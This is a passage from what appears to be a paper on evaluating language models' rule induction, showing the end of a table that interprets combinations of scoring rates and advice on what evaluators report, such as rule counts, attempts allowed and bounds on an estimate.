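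| Low | Low | Low | High | The model misses rules and would struggle to code them anyway | The output scores, and a range for $u$ |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The rules are too hard to use, or the descriptions are poor | No conclusion about rule induction until a retest with new descriptions |
| High | Low | Any | Any | The descriptions are poor, or the programs enumerate the examples | The problem with the check, and no estimate of $u$ |

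Whatever the pattern, an evaluator should report the number of rules used to calculate each rate, the attempts and feedback allowed, and how they estimated $g$. If they did not measure the translation rate on rules that the model found, they should give the bound $t-s$ instead of a single value for $u$. Publishing the result for every task in every condition takes little extra work, and it would let other researchers build the two-by-two table, which they cannot do from the published GPT-4 results.
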